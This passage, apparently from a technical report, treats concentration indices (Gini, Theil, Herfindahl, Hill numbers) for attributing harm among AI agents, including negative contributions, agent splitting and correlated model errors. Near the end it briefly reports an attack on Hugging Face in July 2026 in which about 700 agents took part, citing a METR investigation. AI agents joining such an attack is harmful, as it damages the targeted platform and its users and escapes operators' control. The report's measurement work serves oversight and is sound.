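| 0 | number of agents that contributed anything | 4 |
| 1 | exponential of the entropy | 3.3 |
| 2 | reciprocal of the Herfindahl index | 2.9 |
| ∞ | reciprocal of the largest share | 2 |

The parameter q sets how much large contributors count. At q = 0, every contributor counts equally. At q = 1, agents count in proportion to their shares. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* describes q = 2 as strongly discounting rare species, which correspond to minor contributors when measuring harm. As q approaches infinity, only the largest contributor matters.

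A Hill number never rises as its order q increases. The Hill numbers of order 0, 1 and 2 are the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the reciprocals of the non-zero shares, with each agent weighted by its share. Here the four reciprocals are 2, 4, 6.7 and 10, and the three means are 4, 3.3 and 2.9. According to *Beyond species-area curves* (2026), Hill noted that this decrease is a standard inequality between the three kinds of mean. The means are equal only when all contributing agents have the same share.

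The size of the drop in the Hill number as q increases also shows how unequal the shares are. In Leinster's example, there are eight species of great ape, but more than 99.9% of individual apes are human, so the Hill number is 8 at q = 0 and barely above 1 at q = 2. Eight agents that all took part in a harm would show the same drop if one of them did nearly all of it.

### Hurley and Rickard's six properties

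One way to choose among indices is to decide in advance how a good one should behave. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, did this for signal processing, where a signal is sparse if a few of its coefficients hold most of its energy. They took four properties from the economics of wealth inequality and added two from earlier work on sparsity. For harm, the properties read as follows:

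- *Robin Hood*: moving some harm from a larger contributor to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers the index.
- *Scaling*: multiplying every contribution by the same positive number leaves the index unchanged.
- *Rising Tide*: adding the same positive amount to every contribution lowers the index, unless all contributions were equal to begin with.
- *Cloning*: combining the system with an exact copy of itself leaves the index unchanged.
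- *Bill Gates*: once one agent's contribution is large enough, any further increase in it raises the index.
- *Babies*: adding an agent that contributes nothing raises the index.

Of the fifteen measures compared, only the Gini coefficient has all six properties. The Hoyer measure, a rescaled square root of the Herfindahl index, comes second, failing only Cloning.

This result is sometimes useful as an argument for the Gini coefficient, but it is weaker than it sounds because three of the six requirements follow from the other three. Hurley and Rickard prove that any index with Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also have Bill Gates and Babies. Rising Tide follows too, because adding a constant to every contribution and then rescaling to the old total moves each contribution closer to the average, and a series of Robin Hood transfers could do the same. Many indices meet the three basic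 requirements, including the Theil index. The fifteen indices compared did not include Theil, and the two Shannon entropy measures they did include don't use plain shares.

Later work added another index to the list of those that pass. Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, proved that their PQ Index has all six properties. In its most common form it depends on just two numbers already introduced here:

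> PQ Index = 1 − √(effective number / n)

With the effective number from the Herfindahl index, the five agents score 1 − √(2.9 / 5) = 0.24. Sheng and colleagues prove that this form of the index never exceeds the Gini coefficient.

One entry in Hurley and Rickard's comparison also appears to be wrong. They list the square root of the Herfindahl index as failing Rising Tide. But adding 1 to each of the contributions 1, 3 and 5 lowers it from 0.66 to 0.62, and their proof seems to contain an algebraic slip. Adding 10 to each contribution in the five-agent example likewise lowers the Herfindahl index itself, from 0.345 to 0.264. With that entry corrected, the indices in this section compare like this:

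| Index | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Theil index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 − normalised entropy | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Herfindahl index | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Top-1 share | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The top-1 share fails the Robin Hood criterion because transfers among the smaller contributors don't change it. If 2 units of harm moved from C to D, the top-1 share would still be 50%.

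### Which of the properties suit harm

The Robin Hood criterion is hard to object to, because a concentration index should not rise when harm becomes more evenly spread. The Bill Gates criterion is about as uncontroversial, since a system should count as more concentrated when one agent does ever more of the harm.

Scaling is what keeps concentration separate from the total harm. Without it, an index would change when an analyst switched from dollars to cents.

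Rising Tide is more debatable. Suppose all five agents use the same faulty tool, which adds 100 units of harm to each agent's contribution. The total harm rises to 600 and the Gini coefficient drops from 0.46 to 0.08. The lower coefficient correctly describes how the total is distributed, because the harm now comes almost equally from all five agents. But A still contributed 50 more than E, as before. An operator who wants to know whether A is behaving oddly should subtract the tool's harm before computing any index.

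Cloning is the most problematic property because it gives a system of two agents that contribute equally to the risk the same score as a system of two hundred such agents. The Gini coefficient, for example, is 0 for both. The difference matters to an operator, who could review two agents by hand in an afternoon but would struggle to review two hundred. Hurley and Rickard concede that the property is "somewhat controversial".

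They included it because an index should approach a stable value as the sample grows. When they drew larger and larger samples from one fixed distribution, only three of the fifteen measures converged, including the Gini coefficient. This matters if a developer tests 20 AI agents and then deploys 2,000 of the same kind. The Gini coefficient should stay roughly the same if the agents' behaviour does, but the Herfindahl index would fall to about a hundredth of its value simply because there are more agents.

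Cloning also rules out a scale on which a single culprit always scores exactly 1, which many people want. Suppose an index had such a scale. By Cloning, two equal culprits in a system twice the size would also score 1. If one of them then took over all of the other's harm, the score would have to rise above 1 by Robin Hood, but it would also have to equal 1 because there would again be a single culprit. The rescaled Gini coefficient, the normalised entropy and the Hoyer measure all fail Cloning for this reason.

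For the Babies criterion, adding one harmless agent to the example raises the Gini coefficient from 0.46 to 0.55 but leaves the Herfindahl index at 0.345. Whether a harmless agent should raise the measured concentration depends on why it is in the system.

### Two systems that the indices rank differently

Even indices that share most of these properties can disagree. Consider two systems of five agents, P and Q, each with a total harm of 100:

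| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 40, 40, 20, 0, 0 | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Theil index | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Top-1 share | 40% | 60% |
| Top-2 share | 80% | 70% |

P is more concentrated according to the Gini coefficient, the Theil index and the top-2 share, but Q is more concentrated according to the Herfindahl index and the top-1 share. These results are all correct. They differ because P has two agents that did nothing, which pulls its Lorenz curve down at the lower end, while Q has one agent that did more than all the others combined.

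The Lorenz curves of P and Q cross. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple test for this, which works when both systems have the same number of agents and the same total. The test compares the systems' running sums, adding each system's contributions from smallest to largest. If one system's sums are never below the other's, its curve is never below the other's. The sums are 0, 0, 20, 60 and 100 for P, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 for Q. Q's first three sums are larger than P's, but its fourth is smaller.

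The test is worth running before debating which index to use, because the choice affects the ranking only when the curves cross. When the curves of two equally large systems don't cross, a series of Robin Hood transfers turns one into the other, so every index that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling ranks them the same way.

Crossing could be common. Leinster discusses data on marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. In at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site is more diverse depends on the order of the Hill number used. There is no obvious reason to expect crossing to be rarer in multi-agent systems.

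An analyst who wants to blame a few agents can therefore choose the index that gives the highest concentration. Leinster's remedy is to plot the whole curve of the Hill number against q. For P, the Hill number is 3 at q = 0, 2.9 at q = 1 and 2.8 at q = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as q goes to infinity. For Q, the corresponding values are 5, 3.4, 2.5 and 1.7. The curves show that Q has more participants but a more dominant leader. With only a handful of agents, it is better to print the list of contributions.

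### Inequality and fewness

Many of the disagreements have a common source, which is that "concentrated" can mean two things. Relative inequality is how far the contributions depart from an equal split among the agents in the system. Absolute fewness is how small a number of agents did most of the harm, regardless of how many others there were. Three simple systems show the difference:

| System | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
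|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, equal contributions | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 200 agents, equal contributions | 0 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 200 agents, of which 2 did all the harm equally | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 |

The Gini coefficient and the Theil index measure how unequally risk is spread across agents, while the Herfindahl index, the top-k share and the Hill numbers measure how few agents hold it. If a system gains an exact copy of itself, an inequality index stays the same, which is the Cloning property, but a Hill number doubles. Ecologists call this doubling the replication principle, as *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* explains. No index can have both properties, but dividing an effective number of agents by the actual number, n, turns it into a measure of inequality. The PQ Index is built from this ratio.

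Which index to use depends on the decision. An operator who has time to investigate two agents should look at the top-2 share, because it gives the fraction of the harm that the top two account for. Someone planning a larger review needs an effective number to estimate how many agents to cover. The Herfindahl version is suitable if minor contributors hardly matter, and the entropy version if they matter in proportion to the harm they caused. The Gini coefficient is better for checking whether agents that were supposed to behave alike did, or whether a pattern from a small test persists in a larger deployment. The Theil index is the natural choice when the operator suspects a model, role or vendor rather than individual agents.

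People often cite a measure of inequality as evidence that only a few agents matter. Tang and colleagues, for example, inferred a handful of critical agents from Gini coefficients above 0.4. But systems with the same Gini coefficient can have very different effective numbers. If one of 100 agents does 41% of the harm and the other 99 share the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.40 and the effective number is about 6. If 60 of the 100 agents do equal amounts of harm and the other 40 do none, the Gini coefficient is still 0.40, but the effective number is 60.

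## Negative contributions, harmless agents and copies

So far every contribution has been zero or positive, and the list of agents has been fixed. But in many real systems, an agent that checks other agents' work may lower the risk, and an operator can add, split or copy agents in seconds. Any of these can change a concentration index substantially while the harm stays the same.

### Agents that lower the risk

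Suppose five agents, A to E, handle a company's payments and the company loses 100 to fraud. A's actions added 90 to the loss and B's added 60. C and D had no effect. E blocked some of the bad payments, which lowered the loss by 50. The contributions are 90, 60, 0, 0 and −50, and they still add up to 100.

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can both produce negative contributions like E's, depending on the baseline behaviour. If E's baseline is to do nothing, its contribution is −50. If its baseline is to check payments competently, which is what it did, its contribution is 0.

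The usual formulas give impossible or undefined results for this list. The Gini coefficient is 1.36, although it can't normally exceed 0.8 for five agents. The Herfindahl index is 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 1.42, which gives an effective number of 0.7 agents. The top-2 share is 150%. The Theil index is undefined because a negative share has no logarithm.

These indices divide by the total, and a negative contribution both shrinks the total and widens the differences between agents. If E had blocked 140 instead of 50, the net loss would have been only 10 and the Gini coefficient would have been 20.8, even though A and B behaved exactly as before.

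Economists have the same problem with incomes, since a household can lose money. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, conclude that the Gini coefficient then stops being a concentration index and only measures variability relative to the mean. They also show that a coefficient below 1 doesn't rule out negative values. In an Italian survey from 1987, 340 of 7,328 households had negative financial capital gains, yet the Gini coefficient of those gains was 0.88. In 2014, 700 of 8,156 households had negative gains and the coefficient was 3.38, which is only possible when some values are negative.

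### Quick fixes for negative values

One option is to ignore the minus signs, as Hurley and Rickard do by defining all their measures on magnitudes. That is reasonable for a signal, where a coefficient of −50 carries as much energy as one of +50, but not for harm. The list becomes 90, 60, 0, 0 and 50, the Gini coefficient is 0.48, and E appears to be responsible for a quarter of the harm even though it was the only agent that reduced it.

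If four agents contribute +10, +10, −10 and −10, dropping the signs gives each of them 10. The Gini coefficient is then 0 and the harm looks perfectly even, although two agents caused harm and the other two undid it.

Another option is to replace negative values with zero, which De Battisti and colleagues say the OECD recommends for incomes. The list becomes 90, 60, 0, 0 and 0, with a Gini coefficient of 0.64. This coefficient describes how the 150 of added harm was divided and ignores the harm E prevented. Some analysts drop the negative agents instead, which leaves 90, 60, 0 and 0, with a coefficient of 0.55. Dropping E is harder to defend than setting it to zero, because it also changes the number of agents.

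### Published normalisations

Two groups of economists have tried to keep the negative values and still get an index between 0 and 1. Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed the older method in 1982, and Berrebi and Silber completed it in 1985. It uses the Lorenz curve. When the values in the payments example are sorted from smallest to largest, their running totals are −50, −50, −50, 10 and 100, so most of the curve lies below the horizontal axis. The area between the diagonal and the curve is 0.68, of which 0.29 lies below the axis. The ordinary Gini coefficient divides 0.68 by 0.5, the area under the diagonal. The older method divides it by 0.5 + 0.29, which gives 0.86.

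De Battisti and colleagues adapt this to small populations by replacing the 0.5 with 0.4, the largest area that five agents can produce without negative values. This raises the result to 0.98, so the choice of version matters when there are few agents.

The adapted version also has a blind spot near the top of its scale. De Battisti and colleagues list several very different distributions that all score exactly 1. Two of them, read as contributions to a harm, are:

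- 30 from one agent and −2 from each of five others
- 21, 8, 1, −2, −3 and −5

The first list has a single culprit. In the second, three agents added harm, and the largest of them added 70% of it.

The newer method comes from Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), in *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*. It divides the Gini coefficient by the highest value it could have reached with the same total of harm added and the same total of harm removed. In the payments example agents added 150 and removed 50. The coefficient would be highest if one agent had added all 150, another had removed all 50, and the rest had done nothing. That gives 1.6, so the normalised value is 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. The general formula, with P for the harm added and R for the harm removed, is

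> Normalised Gini = Gini × n / (n − 1) × (P − R) / (P + R)

| Treatment of the −50 | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| keep it, with the ordinary formula | 1.36 |
| ignore the minus sign | 0.48 |
| replace it with zero | 0.64 |
| drop the agent | 0.55 |
| Chen, Tsaur and Rhai | 0.86 |
| Raffinetti and colleagues | 0.85 |

The newer index is also a poor measure of how few agents did the harm. It is 0.80 for the list with one harmful agent and 0.83 for the list with three, because it also depends on how unevenly protection is divided among the protective agents.

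The normalised index also fails the Robin Hood property. If we move 50 units of harm from B to E, the contributions become more even, at 90, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The ordinary Gini coefficient falls from 1.36 to 0.76, but the normalised index rises from 0.85 to 0.95. Ostasiewicz and Vernizzi (2017) prove in *Decomposition and Normalization of Absolute Differences* that the index never falls when the smallest positive values cancel out the negative ones.

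As a rule of thumb, De Battisti and colleagues suggest dropping negative values if they make up less than 1% of the data, replacing them with zero if they make up 1 to 5%, and using the newer normalisation alongside the ordinary coefficient if they make up more than 5%. This rule suits surveys of thousands of households, but with five agents, a single negative contribution is already 20% of the data.

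For AI agents, it is usually better to keep two lists, one of agents that added harm (A 90, B 60) and one of agents that removed it (E 50). The Herfindahl index of the first list then has a clear meaning. It is 0.52, so about two agents produced the harm. The same calculation gives 1 for the list with a single culprit and 0.56 for the list with three contributors, which is the expected order. The second list is also useful because it identifies the agents that an operator should be most reluctant to switch off.

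Listing agents with positive and negative contributions separately doesn't help when one agent both adds and prevents harm. An agent that added 80 units of harm with one action and prevented 70 with another has a net contribution of 10, which makes it look almost irrelevant. If the attribution scored individual actions, the analyst can sum each agent's positive and negative scores separately before measuring concentration.

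### No harm, or only one agent

If the contributions add up to zero, the shares are undefined, and so are the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index. The two lists still work if the sum is zero because harm and prevention cancelled out. If it is zero because nothing went wrong, there is nothing to measure, and the correct entry in a results table is "undefined".

A Gini coefficient of 0 means that all agents contributed equally, so it should not be recorded for a run without harm, though a program may do so by default to avoid an error. Suppose an experimenter runs a simulation ten times. Four runs end in harm, each with a Gini coefficient of 0.6, and six end without any. Entering 0 for the harmless runs gives an average of 0.24, which makes the harm look more evenly spread than it was in any of the four harmful runs. The experimenter should report 0.6 and state that it comes from four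 runs.

A total close to zero is nearly as bad if some contributions are negative, as with the earlier value of 20.8. If none are negative, the arithmetic still works with a small total, but small errors in the attribution can largely determine the shares.

With only one agent, the Gini coefficient is 0 because there are no other agents to compare it with, the Herfindahl index is 1 because that agent contributes all the risk, and normalised entropy is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. An experiment that compares a single agent with teams of various sizes should therefore leave the single agent out of the concentration results. Otherwise, a plot of the Gini coefficient against team size would start at 0 and rise for reasons that have little to do with how the agents behave.

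### The range of an index with few agents

Part of that rise comes from the maximum of the Gini coefficient, which the previous section gave as 1 − 1/n. To derive it, let one of n agents contribute c and the others nothing. The agent with c differs by c from each of the other n − 1 agents, and the others don't differ from one another. Counting every pair twice, the differences sum to 2(n − 1)c. The formula divides this by 2 × n × c, which leaves

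> Maximum Gini coefficient = (n − 1) / n

No other distribution can give more, because one could always reach this one by a series of reverse Robin Hood transfers, each of which raises the coefficient. The other indices have bounds that depend on n as well:

| Number of agents | Highest Gini | Lowest Herfindahl | Highest Theil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
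| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A Herfindahl index of 0.5 is the lowest value for two agents but a very high one for a hundred. A Gini coefficient of 0.4 between two agents means that one of them did 90% of the harm. Tang and colleagues treat values above 0.4 as high, but this threshold would need to change with the number of agents.

A dominant agent usually has some company. *Headphones on the wire* (2017) derives the coefficient for the case where one member of a group has a times as much as each of the others:

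> Gini coefficient = (n − 1) / n × (a − 1) / (a − 1 + n)

If one of five agents does ten times as much harm as each of the others, the coefficient is only 0.51. At a hundred times as much harm, it rises to 0.76, still below 0.8.

Dividing the Gini coefficient by its maximum is the same as multiplying it by n / (n − 1), as the textbook *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) does for its "normalised" version. The factor arises because the ordinary formula averages differences over all n² pairs of agents, including n pairs that match an agent with itself and always have a difference of zero. The corrected version averages only over pairs of different agents. De Battisti and colleagues point out that Corrado Gini's original 1914 definition was the corrected one.

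The Herfindahl index has a counterpart, which moves its minimum to zero:

> Normalised Herfindahl index = (Herfindahl index − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

For the running example of 50, 25, 15, 10 and 0, this gives (0.345 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.18. Both corrections make it easier to compare small systems of different sizes, but the corrected Gini coefficient no longer has the Cloning property. Anyone who reports a value for a handful of agents should also give n.

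### Harmless agents

As the previous section showed, adding a harmless agent raises the Gini coefficient but leaves the Herfindahl index unchanged. If five harmless agents join the running example, the contributions become 50, 25, 15, 10 and six zeros. The Gini coefficient then rises from 0.46 to 0.73 and the Theil index from 0.40 to 1.09, while the Herfindahl index stays at 0.345.

The effect on the Gini coefficient follows an exact rule:

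> Gini coefficient = fraction of harmless agents + fraction of contributors × Gini coefficient among the contributors

The four contributors alone have a coefficient of 0.325. Adding one harmless agent raises it to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.325 = 0.46, and adding six raises it to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.73. Adding another 90 idle agents to those ten would raise it to 0.97, which someone could present as proof that the system is excellent apart from a few bad agents. The formula implies that the coefficient can never be lower than the fraction of harmless agents, as *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family* (2015) also shows.

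A high Gini coefficient across all agents can come from harmless agents or from differences among the harmful ones. Reporting the two parts separately shows the reader which it is, for example "six of ten agents did no harm, and the Gini coefficient among the other four was 0.33".

It is harder to decide which harmless agents to count. A sensible test is whether the agent could have contributed to the harm. If ten agents had access to the company's account and six of them refused to make a fraudulent payment, those refusals are evidence of how the agents behave, and leaving the six out would make the system look worse than it is. A translation agent with no access to the account should be left out, because its not making the payment is no evidence about fraud. The test needs some care, since an agent without payment rights might still have been able to forge an invoice for another agent to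 pay.

The operator should settle the list of agents before looking at their contributions. An analyst who removes idle agents afterwards may be tempted to keep whichever list gives the preferred answer. Idle agents don't change the Herfindahl index, so it doesn't depend on this choice, but it also can't show whether four contributors were the entire system or four agents out of a thousand.

### Splitting and merging agents

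An operator can change both indices by redrawing the boundaries between agents. Suppose the operator replaces A with two agents that each do half its work and each contribute 25. The harm is still 100, but the Herfindahl index falls from 0.345 to 0.22 and the Gini coefficient from 0.46 to 0.30. The effective number of agents rises from 2.9 to 4.5, and the largest share halves.

| Change to the five agents | Contributions | Gini | Herfindahl |
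|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50, 25, 15, 10, 0 | 0.46 | 0.345 |
| split A in two | 25, 25, 25, 15, 10, 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| split D in two | 50, 25, 15, 5, 5, 0 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| merge C, D and E | 50, 25, 25 | 0.17 | 0.375 |
| split every agent in two | 25, 25, 12.5, 12.5, 7.5, 7.5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Splitting a contributor always lowers the Herfindahl index and merging two contributors always raises it, because the square of a sum of positive numbers is larger than the sum of their squares. But either change can raise or lower the Gini coefficient. An operator who wants a low Gini coefficient could split the worst agent or merge the least harmful ones. Merging C, D and E lowers it to 0.17 without changing A.

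An agent's contribution can be split across several names without any bad intent. Software that starts extra copies of an agent when the workload is high will lower the Herfindahl index on busy days. An agent that restarts after a crash may appear in the log under a new name, which also splits its contribution.

Splitting an agent can also change the total harm attributed to its job. If two agents, A and B, are both necessary for a harm of 100, each has a Shapley value of 50. If the operator replaces A with two agents that each do an indispensable half of its job, all three agents get 33.3, and the total for A's job rises to 66.7. If either of the two new agents could do the whole job alone, they get 16.7 each, and the total for A's job falls to 33.3. The table above assumes the simplest case, in which splitting divides a contribution without changing its total.

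One remedy is to define an agent by what the operator can act on separately. Two copies with the same instructions and permissions, which the operator would always retrain or shut down together, are better counted as one agent. Another remedy is to compute the index at several levels, such as the copy, the role, the model and the company. An operator can double the number of copies much more easily than the number of companies.

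### Groups of agents on the same model

The Theil and Herfindahl indices make it possible to move between these levels exactly. For any division of the agents into groups, let s be a group's share of the harm and p its fraction of the agents. Then

> Theil index = sum of s × ln(s / p) + sum of s × (Theil index within the group)

> Herfindahl index = sum of s² × (Herfindahl index within the group)

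In the previous section's example, A and B run on one model and C, D and E on another. The first formula gave a total of 0.40, with 0.25 between the models and 0.15 within them. The Herfindahl index can be calculated from the same grouping. A and B account for 75% of the harm, divided two to one, so the first model's internal index is 0.556. The second model accounts for the other 25% and has an internal index of 0.52. The overall index is 0.75² × 0.556 + 0.25² × 0.52 = 0.345, as before.

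If we treat each model as a single contributor, the index is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, or 1.6 effective models. The 2.9 effective agents then equal 1.6 effective models times 1.8 effective agents per model.

The Gini coefficient has no such formula. Zagier (1983), in *Inequalities for the Gini Coefficient of Composite Populations*, notes that the sizes, means and Gini coefficients of the groups don't determine the coefficient of the whole, and derives upper and lower bounds for it. For example, suppose two agents on one model contribute 20 each, and three agents on another contribute either 30, 20 and 10 or 32, 16 and 12. The second group has a total of 60 and a Gini coefficient of 0.22 in both cases, but the coefficient for all five agents is 0.16 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

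Decomposing the Theil index divides up only the differences between agents, so it misses any cause that affects all agents equally. If all five agents run on the same model, the between-model part of the index is zero and the formula assigns all the inequality to individual agents, even though the model could be the reason that any of them did harm. To detect this, an operator would have to compare the total harm with that of a similar system running on another model.

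### Correlated errors between models

Evidence suggests that copies of a model don't fail independently, which weakens the case for counting them separately. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

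They express the lost independence as an effective number of forecasters:

> Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two of them. The formula gives the number of independent forecasters whose average error would vary as much as that of the N copies. For ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, this number is 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps because the value cannot exceed 1/ρ. The measured value stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the market grew from 5 copies to 40.

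This number and the effective number of agents from the Herfindahl index measure different things. Suppose all ten copies make the same mistake and each contributes 10 to a harm of 100. The Gini coefficient is 0 and the Herfindahl index gives 10 effective agents, the lowest concentration possible for ten agents. The correlation suggests little more than one independent source of error. Both results are correct, but an operator who looked only at the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index would conclude that there was no single thing to fix.

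Mixing models still leaves their errors substantially correlated. When Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers, the correlation between errors was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as low as mixing models did. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which Begin and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the correlations.

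*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even closer agreement among larger models. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for members of a human crowd. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. One pair from different companies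 agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Some of this agreement is less worrying, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and independent models would tend to choose them too. Using random choice as the benchmark therefore overstates how much of the agreement is excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for the plausibility of wrong answers by estimating, for each question, how often the other models in the test agree when they are wrong.

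A tempting wrong answer can still cause harm when every agent chooses it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. For an operator using the vote as a safeguard, it matters little whether the models agree because they had similar training or because the question is misleading. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that such failures are hard to notice, since agents that are all wrong in the same way seem to have confirmed each other's work.

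Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues also simulated job applicants being rejected by every firm, which is closer to a harm. They had language models rank the applicants for up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% were. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake.

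An applicant ends up with no interview only if all 20 models reject them, so each model is necessary and they all contribute equally, with a Shapley value of one twentieth each. The Gini coefficient is therefore 0 for every excluded applicant. It would also be 0 if the firms had ranked people at random, even though such exclusions would then have been about sixty times rarer. A concentration index is the same in both cases because correlation changes how often the harm occurs but not how it is divided among the agents.

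*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates that difference in dollars, using a model of the risk rather than measurements. It calculates how much capital a firm would need to hold against rare, large losses caused by its agents. A single agent requires $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the requirement falls to $153 per agent because their losses rarely coincide. If all 256 share one base model, it is $782 per agent, about five times the figure for independent agents. The agents within each fleet are interchangeable, so each carries an equal share of the risk.

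### Counting the agents in the Hugging Face incident

Several of these problems combined in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

If those 700 had contributed equally, the Gini coefficient would be the fraction of agents that did nothing, 500 / 1,200 = 0.42. But METR's counts only show how many agents participated, not how much each contributed. If 70 of the participants had done all the damage in equal parts, the coefficient would be 0.94. The true value could therefore be anywhere from 0.42 to almost 1.

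Even the minimum coefficient depends on which agents count as bystanders. Infobae reported figures for a different set of agents, over 90% of 533 active agents. With those figures, equal contributions would give a coefficient below 0.10.

A single developer, OpenAI, ran all of the agents, so the Herfindahl index across developers would be 1 however the agents had divided the work. If 700 agents contributed equally, the index across agents would be about 0.0014, the lowest value possible for a system of that size.

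## How much concentration chance alone produces

If ten accidents happen at random among five identical agents, the probability that each agent has exactly two is only 1.2%, and the Gini coefficient of their accident counts averages 0.31. That average falls as accidents accumulate, to 0.10 with 100 accidents and 0.03 with 1,000.

A concentration index therefore needs a chance benchmark, the value expected if the agents differed only by luck. Different kinds of luck give different benchmarks. The three below are this report's own calculations for idealised cases, and they use the ordinary Gini coefficient.

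### A harm divided at random

Imagine the harm as a stick that n − 1 cuts at random points divide among n agents. Every way of dividing the harm is then equally likely, and the expected Gini coefficient is

> (n − 1) / 2n

When total risk is divided uniformly at random among n agents, the expected Gini coefficient is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 0.45 for 10 agents and 0.475 for 20. The agents' shares have the same proportions as independent draws from an exponential distribution, in which the average difference between two draws equals the mean. The Gini coefficient divides the average difference by twice the mean, which gives 1/2 for pairs of different agents. It also includes each agent paired with itself, and these zero differences lower the result to (n − 1)/(2n).

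This argument treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, which isn't generally valid. It works here because the exponential is a gamma distribution, and *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (Vila and Saulo, 2025) proves that the corrected Gini coefficient, the one multiplied by n/(n − 1), is unbiased for gamma distributions.

When a harm is divided at random among n agents, the largest share averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n. With 10 agents, the largest share averages 29%, and the three largest together average 63%. So if three out of ten agents caused nearly two thirds of a harm, that is about as much concentration as a random division would produce on average.

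The split of harm in the five-agent example used so far is close to what chance alone would produce. Random cuts would divide a harm of 100 into pieces of about 46, 26, 16, 9 and 4 on average, while A to E contributed 50, 25, 15, 10 and 0. The example's Gini coefficient is 0.46, compared with the benchmark of 0.40. About 95% of random divisions among five agents have a Gini coefficient between 0.18 and 0.62, so 0.46 is no evidence that A is unusual. For ten agents, the range is 0.28 to 0.62.

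The random stick model assumes that contributions can't be negative and that they vary widely by chance, as when each comes mostly from one event of unpredictable size. If each contribution is instead the sum of many small independent events, identical agents will have much more similar contributions, and 0.45 would be surprisingly high.

### Contributions that are only noise

Contributions can also scatter around zero, for example when an agent's actions raise the risk about as often as they lower it. Suppose the contributions are independent draws from one normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the analyst drops the minus signs before computing the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is then about 0.38 for 10 agents, 0.40 for 20, and √2 − 1, or 0.41, for a large population. The threshold of 0.4 that Tang and colleagues used is therefore close to what chance alone would produce.

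For two such contributions a and b, the absolute difference between |a| and |b| equals the smaller of |a − b| and |a + b|. The variables a − b and a + b are independent and normal, with √2 times the standard deviation of a, so the average difference is √2 × m, where m is the average of the smaller of |a| and |b|. The average difference is also 2μ − 2m, where μ is the average of |a|, because the difference between two values is their sum minus twice the smaller. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing the average difference by 2μ gives √2 − 1.

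For ten agents, multiplying 0.414 by (n − 1)/n gives 0.37 instead of 0.38, because the correction is only approximate outside the gamma family. It is also inexact for populations that mix several types, and agents that differ may well form such a population. *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (Vila and Saulo, 2025) shows this inexactness for mixtures of gamma distributions.

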